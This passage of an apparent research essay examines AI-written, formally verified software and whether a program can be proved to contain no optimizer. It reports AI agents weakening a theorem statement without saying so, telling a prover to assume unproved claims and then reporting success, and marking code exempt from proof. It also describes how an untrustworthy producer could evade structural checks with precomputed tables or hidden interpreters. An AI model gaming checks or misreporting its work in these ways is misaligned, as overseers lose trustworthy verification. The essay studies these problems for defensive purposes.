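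Nobody recorded how many hours the supervisors spent. They divided the work into phases, explained some steps in ordinary language and reviewed the results. The agent often worked unattended for hours, though Paraskevopoulou had to correct two commands by hand at the end of one file. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* likewise found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to act as "project manager".

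Paraskevopoulou was most concerned by an incident involving programs that run forever. In the earlier proof, the experts counted steps to show that such programs keep running after compilation. If the source program hasn't finished after some number of steps, the compiled program must still be running after at least that many. This argument fails for the new pass because compilation can remove steps. For example, calling a function stored in one variable on a value stored in another takes three steps in the source program and two in the compiled program.

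The agent removed the step count from the statement it was supposed to prove, rather than reporting the problem. The supervisors noticed only when they reached the top-level theorem. Later, the agent explained the obstacle correctly and gave a counterexample, but it couldn't repair the proof. The finished theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate. A compiler could satisfy it and still turn a program that runs forever into one that stops with a wrong answer.

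A consumer can guard against such changes by fixing the final theorem in advance, as Necula and Lee's consumer does. A producer can then still weaken an intermediate statement, but it has to derive the fixed theorem from the weaker version. The consumer also has to fix the definitions used in the theorem.

### Security software in SPARK

Tobias Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* describes the largest project, in which AI agents wrote encryption routines, software for secure network connections and a messaging program in SPARK. The project used GPT-5.5 at first and then Claude Opus 4.8, with no visible change in quality. A supervisor chose among the agents' proposals and reviewed specifications but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. The collection has about 77,700 lines of code, and the verification tool GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations about it. These totals include 1,800 lines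 and 5,039 obligations from a hash map that a person wrote.

For several standard components, such as the AES cipher, GNATprove established that the code computes the right function. For most of the collection, including the newer encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, it established only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or overflowing a number. Those proofs don't ensure that the code encrypts correctly, and two defects passed verification for this reason.

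FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes, comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof still passed, because packing the wrong number of bits doesn't cause a run-time error. The code also matched the published test values for the smallest size, and the mistake showed up only when it was checked against the test values for the larger sizes.

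The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Both computers derive their encryption keys by hashing four pieces of data in a fixed order:

```
Standard:       HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
Agent's code:   HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

K is the secret the two computers share, H is a hash of their opening exchange, and X is a letter that identifies the key. Swapping two items doesn't cause a run-time error either. The opening exchange succeeded because it doesn't use these keys. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

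A specification of each function's output could have caught both mistakes, provided the agent didn't copy its misreading into the specification. Timing leaks need a different kind of specification, because an encryption routine can return correct results and still reveal its key through how long it takes. Philipp therefore used special tests for timing leaks, but they don't prove that no leak exists.

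The agents also bypassed the prover. When an early version of one encryption scheme failed its checks, an agent inserted commands telling GNATprove to assume the unproved statements, and then reported success. After the instructions forbade this, agents marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof. Banning exemptions wouldn't work because GNATprove can't analyse some code, such as the code that handles network connections, so Philipp relies on human review to tell which exemptions are legitimate.

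### Success rates on benchmarks

In each of these projects, people chose the task and reported the result, so the projects don't show how often AI agents fail. Benchmarks give a better idea of that. The table shows the best result for each test, leaving out results that combine several models.

| Test | Date | What the model receives | Tasks | Best system | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding in Dafny | September 2025 | Specification | about 2,300 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
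| Vericoding in Verus | September 2025 | Specification | 2,166 | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| Vericoding in Lean | September 2025 | Specification | 2,361 | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| DafnyBench | September 2025 | Specification and program | 782 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| Verina, Clever and AlgoVeri (Lean) | March 2026 | Specification and program | 427 | Goedel-Code-Prover | 62.0% |
| Verina (Lean) | August 2026 | Specification | 189 | GPT-5.5 with P³ | 77.2% |
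| AlgoVeri (Lean) | August 2026 | Specification | 77 | Claude Opus 4.7 with P³ | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 (Lean) | August 2026 | Specification | 108 | Claude Opus 4.7 with P³ | 22.2% |

The full vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, some of which Bursuc and colleagues set aside as faulty. Their headline success rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean are higher than those in the table because they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. When they inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications distorted by an earlier translation between languages. The models had solved these tasks as written, but the specifications didn't match what the benchmark's designers intended.

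Progress has been fast. On DafnyBench, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in September 2025. On Verina, a set of introductory programming exercises, the change looks even larger. The best single model solved 15.3% of the Lean tasks in September 2025. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 with ordinary Lean tools solved 72.0%, and P³ raised this to 77.2%. Part of the increase comes from a larger budget, since the 2025 models had five attempts, while the 2026 agents could spend up to $30 and three hours on each task.

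Search also explains much of the result in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's model has 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and is trained to break a theorem into simpler lemmas. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem, and a testing tool tries random inputs to find false lemmas. The model then proves each lemma separately, using Lean's error messages to revise its proofs. On Verina, it solved 29.1% of the tasks with one run per task and 68.8% with 32. The best of the larger models tested for comparison solved 23.8% of all 427 tasks. The comparison is uneven, though, because most of those models had to write each proof in one pass and the computing budgets differed.

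The testing tool also found inputs on which 47 of the 427 programs violated their specifications, so no proof of correctness exists for those programs. The system could neither prove nor refute the remaining 115 tasks, or 27%.

Lean4Commit0 is the closest of these tests to everyday programming. Li and colleagues took a few central functions from each of 108 open-source libraries and wrote Lean specifications for them. In one task, based on a library for managing remote computers, a program stores settings with different priorities. The model has to prove that looking up a setting returns the stored value, and that a high-priority value overrides a low-priority one. These proofs have to connect several functions, which may explain why success rates are much lower than on Verina. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

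### What the benchmark tasks leave out

Even in Lean4Commit0, the model writes new Lean functions that imitate a small part of an existing library, rather than verifying the library itself. Most of the other benchmarks consist of single functions. Models can typically solve the vericoding tasks in under 100 lines, and Bursuc and colleagues found that longer solutions were more likely to fail. These results are therefore little evidence of how models would perform on an operating system or a web browser, where a proof about one part may depend on facts about thousands of others.

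The benchmarks also mostly avoid concurrency, where several processes run at once and their steps can interleave in many ways. But Veil, a tool built on Lean, has verified protocols that let many computers agree on a result, and de Moura reports that for simpler protocols, Claude Code can find most of the necessary invariants within minutes. He doesn't give a success rate, and a proof about a protocol's design doesn't automatically cover the program that implements it.

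These benchmarks also supply the specifications. In ordinary work, people often discover what they want only after seeing a program do something else. Writing a specification can be hard even for a small task. Li and colleagues found that agents satisfied formal specifications with impractically slow programs, since the specifications constrained the answers but not the running time. Li and colleagues added instructions in English about which algorithm to use or how fast the program should be, but Lean can't check whether a program follows those.

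Larger projects are under way. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that he had ten AI agents build a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean, and that he wrote none of the code. Lean FRO (2026) describes Signal Shot, a joint project with the makers of the messaging app Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. It aims to verify both the Signal protocol and the Rust program that implements it. If it succeeds, it will provide much better evidence about large existing software than any of these benchmarks.

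### Proofs about answers

Proof-carrying output, which Hasan recommends, extends proof-carrying code from programs to answers. Suppose a school asks an AI for a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. The school's software can check the timetable directly, without knowing how the AI found it. If the AI replies that no such timetable exists, it has to supply a proof, which the software can also check without knowing how the AI found it.

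Attaching evidence to each answer suits language models because the consumer needs evidence only for that answer, not for the whole network. But every new answer needs new evidence, whereas a proof about a program covers all of its inputs. Many answers also have no formal specification. An AI can prove that a medical dose follows from stated rules and measurements, but not that the measurements are right or that the rules suit the patient.

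### Cost

AI-written proofs are still long. Goedel-Code-Prover's successful proofs averaged 130 to 167 lines, depending on the benchmark, and the longest took 680 lines. The example program in its paper is only seven lines long. A person writing 23 lines of proof for each line of code, about the ratio for seL4, would spend most of the project on the proof. An AI can write those lines with much less human labor, and the consumer never has to read them. But long proofs take more time to check, and someone may have to repair them when the program changes.

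Few projects report what they spent. Li and colleagues give no comparable figures for Goedel-Code-Prover's computing costs. For P³, the $30 limit gives a rough upper bound. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 24 of the 108 library tasks, so each solved task cost at most $135 on average, including the failed attempts. That is cheap compared with an expert's time, but a consumer who needs one particular program may find that it is among the 84 tasks the model didn't solve.

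Philipp gives the clearest figures for human effort. Two of the quantum-resistant encryption schemes and the SSH program together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. FrodoKEM took about 6 of those hours, whereas a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable program with the same kind of proof. Philipp estimates that AI reduced the human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, but the estimate comes from one comparison, and the proof ruled out only run-time errors. Proving that FrodoKEM encrypts correctly would have taken more work. Philipp's team proved full correctness only for components with relatively simple mathematics.

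Cheaper and more capable models will probably make more of these proofs feasible. One may be CertiCoq's missing theorem about programs that run forever, since Paraskevopoulou thinks changing how the proof counts steps would be enough. Philipp also wants to add a tool that can prove security properties of whole protocols. Other requirements have no formal statement to prove. For example, Philipp's messaging program needs a smooth and visually acceptable interface, and a better prover wouldn't help with that until somebody defined "smooth" precisely enough to check.

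## Can "contains no optimizer" be stated precisely

"Optimizer" has the same problem as "smooth", since researchers disagree about how to define it. They have proposed at least five definitions of an optimizer, or of the related idea of an agent (a system that acts to achieve goals). Most are meant for recognising optimizers, for which one clear example is enough, but a proof that a program contains no optimizer has to exclude every possible example.

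Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, worries that people may write code with optimizers in it without realising. He uses a bottle cap to show that one definition of optimization is too broad. Under that definition, a system optimizes for an outcome if there is more of that outcome than there would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap qualifies because water would spill without it, but it doesn't optimize anything. Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that the definition also misses real optimizers. If an identical chess engine stands ready to take over from the one that is playing, removing the first engine wouldn't change the game, even though it was searching for good moves.

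### Eight test cases

The bottle cap and seven programs make a useful test set for the five definitions:

- a routine that sorts a list of numbers
- a program that fits a line to measured points with a formula
- a program that fits the same line by gradient descent, which means improving a guess in small steps
- a satisfiability solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true
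- a chess engine, which looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions
- a table that holds the engine's move for every position
- an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives as data

The two line-fitting programs look for the slope b that makes the squared error smallest, for a line through the origin:

```
error(b)  =  Σ (yᵢ − b·xᵢ)²

formula:     b = Σ xᵢ·yᵢ / Σ xᵢ²
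descent:     b := 0, then repeat   b := b + η·Σ xᵢ·(yᵢ − b·xᵢ)
```

For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the formula gives 10/5 = 2. With a step size η of 0.1, gradient descent produces 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Apart from rounding, the two programs return the same answer.

### Search with an explicit objective

For Hubinger and colleagues, an optimizer's search for high-scoring options has to be internal, and its objective has to be "explicitly represented within the system". They don't write this as a formula, but a direct attempt would be:

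```
p contains an optimizer if, for some way of reading p's memory
as options and scores:
    p generates several options,
    p computes a score for each of them, and
    the scores determine which option p uses.
```

The chess engine fits this definition, but the move table doesn't. The engine that filled the table was an optimizer, as was the person who designed the bottle cap. To prove that a program contains no optimizer, a producer would have to show that no way of reading its memory satisfies all three conditions.

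The word "explicitly" makes the definition hard to apply. The gradient-descent program computes only a direction in which the error falls, not error(b) itself, yet Hubinger and colleagues count such learning algorithms as optimizers. But a routine that finds the smallest number in a list meets the definition literally, because the numbers are both the options and their scores. Selection sort repeats that routine until the list is in order, so it would contain an optimizer. Counting sort wouldn't, because it only tallies how often each value occurs and then writes the values out in order.

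A consumer could exclude such small cases by requiring, say, a thousand options, but search may not be the right thing to forbid. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but admit they don't know whether it is necessary or sufficient for them.

### Convergence despite interference

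Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at what happens to a whole physical system over time. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a small set of target states, and it still does so if someone disturbs it on the way. Written as a condition:

```
For every starting state in the basin B,
and after any interference of an allowed kind,
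the system reaches the target set T, which is much smaller than B.
```

Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeating x := x − 0.004·x·(x² − 2). If someone overwrites x while the program is running, it still converges. The gradient-descent program for fitting a line recovers in the same way, but the line-fitting formula doesn't, because overwriting one of its sums makes the answer wrong. A satisfiability solver that keeps changing values until the logical formula is true can recover if someone alters those values, but a solver that crosses off each combination it has tried may miss the solution if someone alters its list.

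The bottle cap fails for two reasons. It has to start from the same states it maintains, those with the water inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. The cap also does nothing to bring back a water molecule that gets outside.

A proof needs an exact statement of the basin, which is easy to get wrong. Flint takes the basin of the square-root program to be every number the computer can represent. But starting at −1 leads to −√2, starting at 0 makes the program stop at once because the slope there is zero, and starting at 100 makes x grow until the computer can no longer represent it. A proof that a program contains no optimizer would have to consider every basin, target and kind of interference, and it would need a threshold, since Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree.

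Requiring such a proof would also rule out software that people want. For example, engineers design file-transfer programs to resend lost data until the whole file has arrived, so these programs converge on a small target despite interference.

The word "contains" is another difficulty. Flint argues that it often makes no sense to ask which part of an optimizing system does the optimizing. A person earning money needs a liver, for example, but that doesn't make the liver an optimizer. The consumer could instead require that the program and its surroundings together not form an optimizing system. This would classify the chess engine and the move table the same way, because if someone moves a piece during a game, the table has a move for the new position too, so it also steers the board towards a win.

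### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. It might be a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or an agent, which chooses outputs that serve a goal. If both are equally likely at the outset, then:

```
P(agent | behaviour)  =  G / (G + D)
```

G is the average probability of the observed behaviour over a list of possible goals, allowing for some mistakes. D is the average probability of the same behaviour over a list of possible rules. Each average can give more weight to simpler goals or rules.

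They tested this on an object moving around a grid with four balloons as its possible goals. A rule determined each move from the object's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. When the object ran in circles, the calculation classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

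The calculation uses only behaviour, so the chess engine and the move table get the same result. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo's policy network, which can play go well without looking ahead. A full description of the network is a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple.

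With finite lists of goals and rules, the consumer can state an exact requirement, such as P(agent) staying below 1% for every history the program could produce. A producer might be able to prove this, but the proof would exclude only the listed goals, and the result would depend on the listed rules. If the consumer added the chess engine's own code to the rules, for example, the engine would look much more like a device. The most general version weights all computable rules by length, and no algorithm can calculate it exactly. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to an observer, because every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device.

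### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on three squares of icy ground. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, but one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the mouse learned that the cheese was now on the left with probability 0.9, it would go left instead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, and the same goes for the bottle cap.

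In their formal version, each variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. Roughly, a variable D is a decision aimed at a variable U if it passes two tests:

```
1. Changing U's mechanism changes D's mechanism,
   even when U has no further effects.
2. The same change makes no difference to D's mechanism
   when D has no effects.
```

Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind correctly identify every decision and goal under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always respond optimally.

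To prove that a program contains no optimizer, its producer would have to show that its decision rule would stay the same however the effects of its actions changed. This is often trivial for a finished program. A chess engine with a fixed decision rule would keep using it if the rules of chess changed, so by this test it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat and a trained policy that no longer learns.

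They add that a test for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system. A thermostat's designers, for example, would have built it differently for a room with a cooler instead of a heater. This makes the definition much too broad for AI-written code. An AI code generator would have written a different sorting routine for a different task, so the routine and its generator together count as an agent.

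### A numerical score

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal. For each level of success at the goal, they construct a model that reaches this level but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The score uses whichever of these models predicts best:

```
score  =  average log-probability the best model gives to the choices
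          −  average log-probability under random choice
```

Suppose a mouse chooses between two directions and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives the two directions the same probabilities, so its average log-probability is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from random.

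A consumer could require that the score stay below some limit for every goal in a set. The set can't include every goal, because any deterministic program, even a sorting routine, scores the maximum on the goal of producing exactly the outputs it does produce. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals that concern other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. But if a program pursues a goal nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. They warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness".

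The score also describes behaviour only in a particular environment, so a program that pursues a goal only in unusual circumstances could score near zero. When the goal is unknown, the algorithm for computing the score in general finds only a lower bound, because its search can miss the best-fitting goal. A lower bound can help show that a program is goal-directed, but certifying that it is not requires an upper bound.

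Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask, for example, how one would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. They also consider two mice that watch each other. A model of either mouse has to include its reasoning about the other, which quickly makes the calculation impractical.

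The result does depend on the model, but a consumer can write the model, the variables and the set of goals into the specification. This makes the requirement exact, and it may be provable if the model is small enough. The weak step is inferring from a low score in this model that the program contains no optimizer.

### Five definitions on the same programs

The papers that propose these definitions don't cover most of the eight cases, so the table below gives the most natural reading of each definition. The third column assumes an observer who knows no shorter rule for playing chess than the engine's code. The fourth treats a program's input as something it observes and leaves out the process that created it.

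| Test case | Internal search | Robust convergence | Agent, not device | Adapts to a changed world | High score for an obvious goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Borderline | No | Yes |
| Line fitting by formula | No | No | Borderline | No | Yes |
| Line fitting by gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Borderline | No | Yes |
| Satisfiability solver | Yes | Depends on the method | Borderline | No | Yes |
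| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, with the board | Yes | No | Yes |
| Table of the engine's moves | No | Yes, with the board | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interpreter | Depends on its input | Depends on its input | Depends on its input | Depends on its input | Depends on its input |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No | No |

No two columns agree. Only the first separates the chess engine from its table.

### A search and the table of its answers

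That separation leads to a dilemma. The three programs below take a whole number n from 0 to 3:

```
search(n):   best := 0
             for k = 1 to 6:
                 if (k − 2n)² < (best − 2n)²  then  best := k
             return best

table(n):    return entry n of [0, 2, 4, 6]

double(n):   return n + n
```

The first program is an exhaustive search. It tries every number from 0 to 6 and keeps the one closest to 2n. The second stores the answers, and the third calculates them directly. The argument then runs as follows:

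1. All three programs return the same answer on every input.
2. An extensional definition must therefore give all three the same verdict.
3. If the verdict is "optimizer", doubling a number is optimization. If it is "not an optimizer", the certificate allows exhaustive search.
4. A structural definition can reject the search and accept the other two. But then someone can change the verdict by rewriting the program, without changing its behaviour at all.

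A programmer can mechanically replace the loop with six separate comparisons, work out their results for each of the four inputs, and keep only the answers. At some point in this process the program stops being a search, and a structural definition needs a rule for where that happens. The same question arises for real software, since chess programs combine search with stored answers for endgames with few pieces.

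An untrustworthy producer could use this freedom. If a search finds harmful outputs, the producer can run it in advance, submit a table of the results, and truthfully prove that the table doesn't search. This is easy for a program with few possible inputs but impossible for full chess, because no computer could store a move for every position.

A structural certificate for source code also doesn't automatically apply to the compiled program. CompCert's theorem covers only behaviour, so extending a proof that the source contains no search to the machine code would need a separate argument.

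Knowing a program's structure can help to predict its behaviour in situations that nobody tested. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a trained neural network that searches for ways to achieve its own objective may pursue that objective competently in unfamiliar surroundings, where a network of simple habits would fail. But a formal proof covers every input, so it leaves no untested situations for any property that the consumer has stated. This reason for caring about structure therefore applies only to properties that the consumer forgot to state.

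### Which properties of code a machine can decide

Rice's theorem concerns only extensional properties, so it doesn't settle whether an algorithm could recognise optimizers by their structure. Intensional properties, which depend on how a program works, vary widely in how hard they are to decide. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 instructions, contains a loop, or halts within 1,000 steps on a given input. But whether a program's running time grows in proportion to the size of its input is undecidable.

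Andrea Asperti's *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (2008) explains many of the undecidable cases. It considers sets of programs that are closed in a particular way:

```
If p is in the set, so is every program that
    computes the same function as p, and
    has a running time that grows at the same rate.
```

No algorithm decides membership of such a set on suitable models of computation, unless the set is empty or contains every program. Rice's theorem requires the set to contain every program that computes the same function as one of its members. Asperti's result does not, so it covers more properties, including the one about running time.

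Under a structural definition, whether a program contains an optimizer isn't determined by the function it computes and roughly how fast it runs. If a program that doubles its input is changed to also run a short search that tries a few numbers and picks the best, it can still compute the same function at nearly the same speed, but it now contains an optimizer. Ignoring searches that don't affect the output doesn't fix this, because the program can compute its answer r, search r and r + 1 for the number closest to r, and return the result. The search now selects the output, but the output is still r.

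Moyen and Simonsen (2019) generalise the result further in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*. *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) describes one version, in which no algorithm decides membership in a set if the set contains every program for one function and its complement contains every program for another. That version doesn't apply to optimizers either, because the trick with r and r + 1 gives every numerical function a program that contains a search, so no such function has only optimizer-free programs.

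These theorems therefore leave room for a decidable definition, and a crude one is easy to write, such as "no loop contains a comparison". A definition based on whether a program ever runs its search routine is undecidable, for the same reason as the question of whether it ever performs a forbidden operation. A producer could still prove the property for one chosen program, but would first need a precise definition of it.

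### Every way of reading a program

To show that a program contains an optimizer, it is enough to point to the parts of its memory that hold the options and the scores. To show that it doesn't, one has to rule out every way of reading its memory as options and scores:

```
For every reading R:   under R, p is not a search guided by an objective.
```

If a program's states can be interpreted in any way, "contains no optimizer" is false for every program that halts after at least one step. We can treat each successive memory state as an option and score it by the number of steps taken so far, so the program always ends with the highest-scoring option it has produced. *Defining optimization* raises the similar difficulty that any system can be described as optimizing for exactly what it did. It doesn't consider this a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

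A definition of "contains no optimizer" can consider only some readings of a program, for example simple ones. A producer could then hide a search in a reading the definition excludes. An interpreter's own code contains no chess engine, but it runs one if it receives the engine as data. An AI could include a small interpreter in a program and store a search routine as a scrambled list of numbers. A checker limited to simple readings would find a loop that fetches numbers and does arithmetic.

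In some restricted languages, a producer can prove a claim about every program at once, by induction on the program's structure. Consider a language without loops or branches, in which a program can only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants. Every value in such a program is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This is true of the inputs and the constants themselves, and both operations preserve it. It follows that no program in the language can return the larger of two inputs:

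```
Suppose   f(a, b) = k + p·a + q·b   always equals the larger of a and b.
f(0, 0) = 0   gives   k = 0
f(1, 0) = 1   gives   p = 1
f(0, 1) = 1   gives   q = 1
Then f(1, 1) = 2, but the larger of 1 and 1 is 1.
```

So selection sort and the chess engine can't be written in this language. But the proof shows that the language excludes optimizers only if the consumer first specifies how a program represents its choice. The language allows a program that returns a − b, for example, and someone who reads a positive result as "take the first option" will say that the program has chosen the higher score.

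The language also allows gradient descent. If the x values are fixed in advance, each step of the line-fitting program multiplies b by a constant and adds a weighted sum of the y values. A producer can write out a hundred such steps without a loop. The resulting program runs a learning algorithm, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer, even though provably no program in the language can pick the larger of two numbers.

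A language with richer operations can still support proofs of this kind if every loop has a fixed length. We can then prove by induction that the number of steps is limited, and so is the number of options a program can examine. Restricting only the arithmetic isn't enough. Baldan and colleagues show that a language with loops can express every computable function even if it allows only linear arithmetic and tests of whether a linear equation holds.

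### Rejecting harmless programs as well

A consumer may not need an exact definition. It could use a conservative rule that rejects any suspicious program, including many harmless ones, as the eBPF verifier does for memory safety. For example, a rule against loops and branches would accept the line-fitting formula but reject the chess engine.

Baldan and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of properties, any decidable test that rejects every program with the property also rejects infinitely many programs without it. As with safe programs that have no proof, these unnecessary rejections aren't a serious problem, because the consumer needs only one program that does the job.

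The consumer does need a reason to believe that the rule catches every optimizer, which again requires a definition of an optimizer. For memory safety, one can prove that the rule is strict enough because unsafe access has an exact definition. For optimizers, one can only prove that the rule catches everything that meets a particular definition. Rejecting any program that meets at least one of the five definitions would reject every deterministic program, because each gets a numerical score of fully goal-directed towards its own outputs. A rule against loops and branches would accept the table of chess moves and the written-out gradient descent.

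Exceptions quickly weaken a conservative rule. Most software needs to sort things, so the consumer might provide a trusted sorting routine and forbid the AI to write its own. But a program can still carry out a search by scoring a thousand plans, using the trusted routine to compare and sort them by score, and taking the first.

The reply works best for narrow tasks that don't involve choosing among many options. It works badly for the warehouse program in the first section, whose purpose is to find the lowest-cost plan for keeping stock. A rule strict enough to exclude search would leave the producer with only a formula, if one exists, or a table of plans that an earlier search had found.

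## Weaker properties that can be proved

A consumer who can't get a certificate that a program contains no optimizer can instead require a provable substitute, called a proxy property. Candidates range from "never writes outside its own memory" to "always returns the right answer". All of them accept some optimizers and reject some harmless programs, which is easiest to see on a smaller planning task than the warehouse one.

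Suppose an AI has to write a module that assigns 8 jobs to 3 identical machines. The module receives eight job lengths, each a whole number from 1 to 4, and returns a machine for each job. The finishing time is the total length of the jobs on the busiest machine, and the consumer wants it to be short. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible assignments. The AI could submit any of these programs:

- an exhaustive search, which scores every assignment and keeps the best
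- a greedy rule, which takes the jobs in order and gives each to the machine with the least work so far (the lowest-numbered one in a tie)
- a local search, which starts from the greedy assignment, tries all 16 ways of moving one job to another machine, makes the best move if it shortens the finishing time, and then does this once more
- a table of the best assignment for every possible input
- a rotation, which sends the jobs to machines 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 whatever their lengths

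### Memory safety and a fixed interface

The easiest property to prove is that the module M uses only the memory and functions the consumer has given it:

```
For every state M can reach:
    if M is about to read address a,     a is in Readable
    if M is about to write address a,    a is in Writable
    if M is about to call function f,    f is in Allowed
```

A producer usually proves this with an invariant, as with Necula's list routine. For the job module, the invariant might be that every job number is between 1 and 8 and every machine number is between 1 and 3, which keeps every array access in bounds. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* points out that memory-safe languages automate most of this work, so the programmer only adds hints such as types.

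Restricting the interface requires a separate policy. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier establishes that a program is memory-safe, but according to *KRAKENGUARD*, it can't impose fine-grained limits on what a safe program does. KrakenGuard also checks every path through the program against a policy on the kernel functions it calls, the memory it uses and the values it returns. Confinement doesn't always need a proof. Google's experimental Kage project, described in Linux Journal's *Google's Kage Project Rethinks Linux Kernel Security With Isolated Device Drivers*, uses a compiler to restrict the memory that device drivers can reach.

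The exhaustive search passes easily because it stores only the lengths, two assignments and a few totals. A harmless module that also wrote its answers to a log file would fail unless the consumer had allowed writing to that file.

### No new code

Memory safety doesn't stop a program from rewriting itself. Appel and Felty's definitions even allow a producer to prove self-modifying code safe. A consumer who wants to rule it out can require:

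```
For every state M can reach:
    the next instruction is inside Code, and
    Code has the same contents as when M was loaded
```

The proof uses the same kind of invariant, with Code excluded from the writable memory and every jump leading to an address inside Code. Linux enforces this for eBPF programs by checking their instructions when they are loaded and then giving them no way to overwrite those instructions. The exhaustive search has the property because its code never changes. A web browser lacks it if it compiles the scripts on pages to machine code as they run.

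A hidden interpreter, like the one in the previous section, is much harder to forbid. Forbidding jumps that depend on data isn't enough:

```
r := c × (a + b)  +  (1 − c) × (a × b)
```

This line adds a and b if c is 1 and multiplies them if c is 0, so a number in memory selects the operation without a jump. A sequence of such lines is a small interpreter. The consumer can reduce the damage by limiting running time, since an interpreter that stops after 240 steps can't finish a program that needs thousands.

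### Termination, time and memory

Termination means that for every input x there is a number n such that M halts within n steps. The usual proof assigns each state a whole number that can't go below zero and falls on every pass through a loop. For the exhaustive search, this can be the number of assignments left to try, which falls from 6,561 to 0. A termination requirement therefore allows this search and any other finite one, but it excludes a harmless dispatcher that waits for new jobs until someone switches it off. Lean normally requires a termination proof before people can reason about a recursive function as a mathematical one.

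A resource bound is stricter because it fixes the numbers in advance:

```
For every input x:
    steps(M, x) ≤ 240    and    memory(M, x) ≤ B
and the code and data of M together take at most K bytes
```

A producer can prove the time bound by giving each state a potential, which is a budget of remaining steps. The potential starts at 240 or less, falls by at least one with every step, and never becomes negative. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) uses this kind of argument for a proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel. The checker sets one counter for time and one for memory, both proportional to the size of its input. It reduces them before each pass through an input-dependent loop, each hash-table probe and each memory allocation. *Keel* uses these counters to prove that the checker always stops within linear time and memory, even if an attacker designs the input.

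A limit of 240 steps also excludes programs that do nothing suspicious. Adding up 300 numbers takes 299 additions, for example.

### What 240 steps exclude

For the job module, each arithmetic operation, comparison or recorded choice counts as one step. The exhaustive search needs more than 6,561 steps. Treating the machines as interchangeable leaves 1,094 assignments, which is still too many to score one by one.

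The local search fits. Its greedy start takes 4 steps per job (two comparisons to find the least busy machine, one addition and one record), or 32 steps for all the jobs. Trying a move takes 6 steps: a subtraction and an addition to update two machines' totals, two comparisons to find the busiest machine, one comparison with the best result so far, and one record. Trying 16 moves twice takes 192 steps, and carrying out two moves adds 6, for a total of 230 steps including the greedy start.

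For job lengths 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, the greedy rule finishes at time 6. The local search's first move reduces this to 5 and its second to 4, the best possible. But for lengths 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the greedy rule puts both long jobs on machine 1 and again finishes at 6. No single move helps, so the local search also returns 6, although the best assignment finishes at 4.

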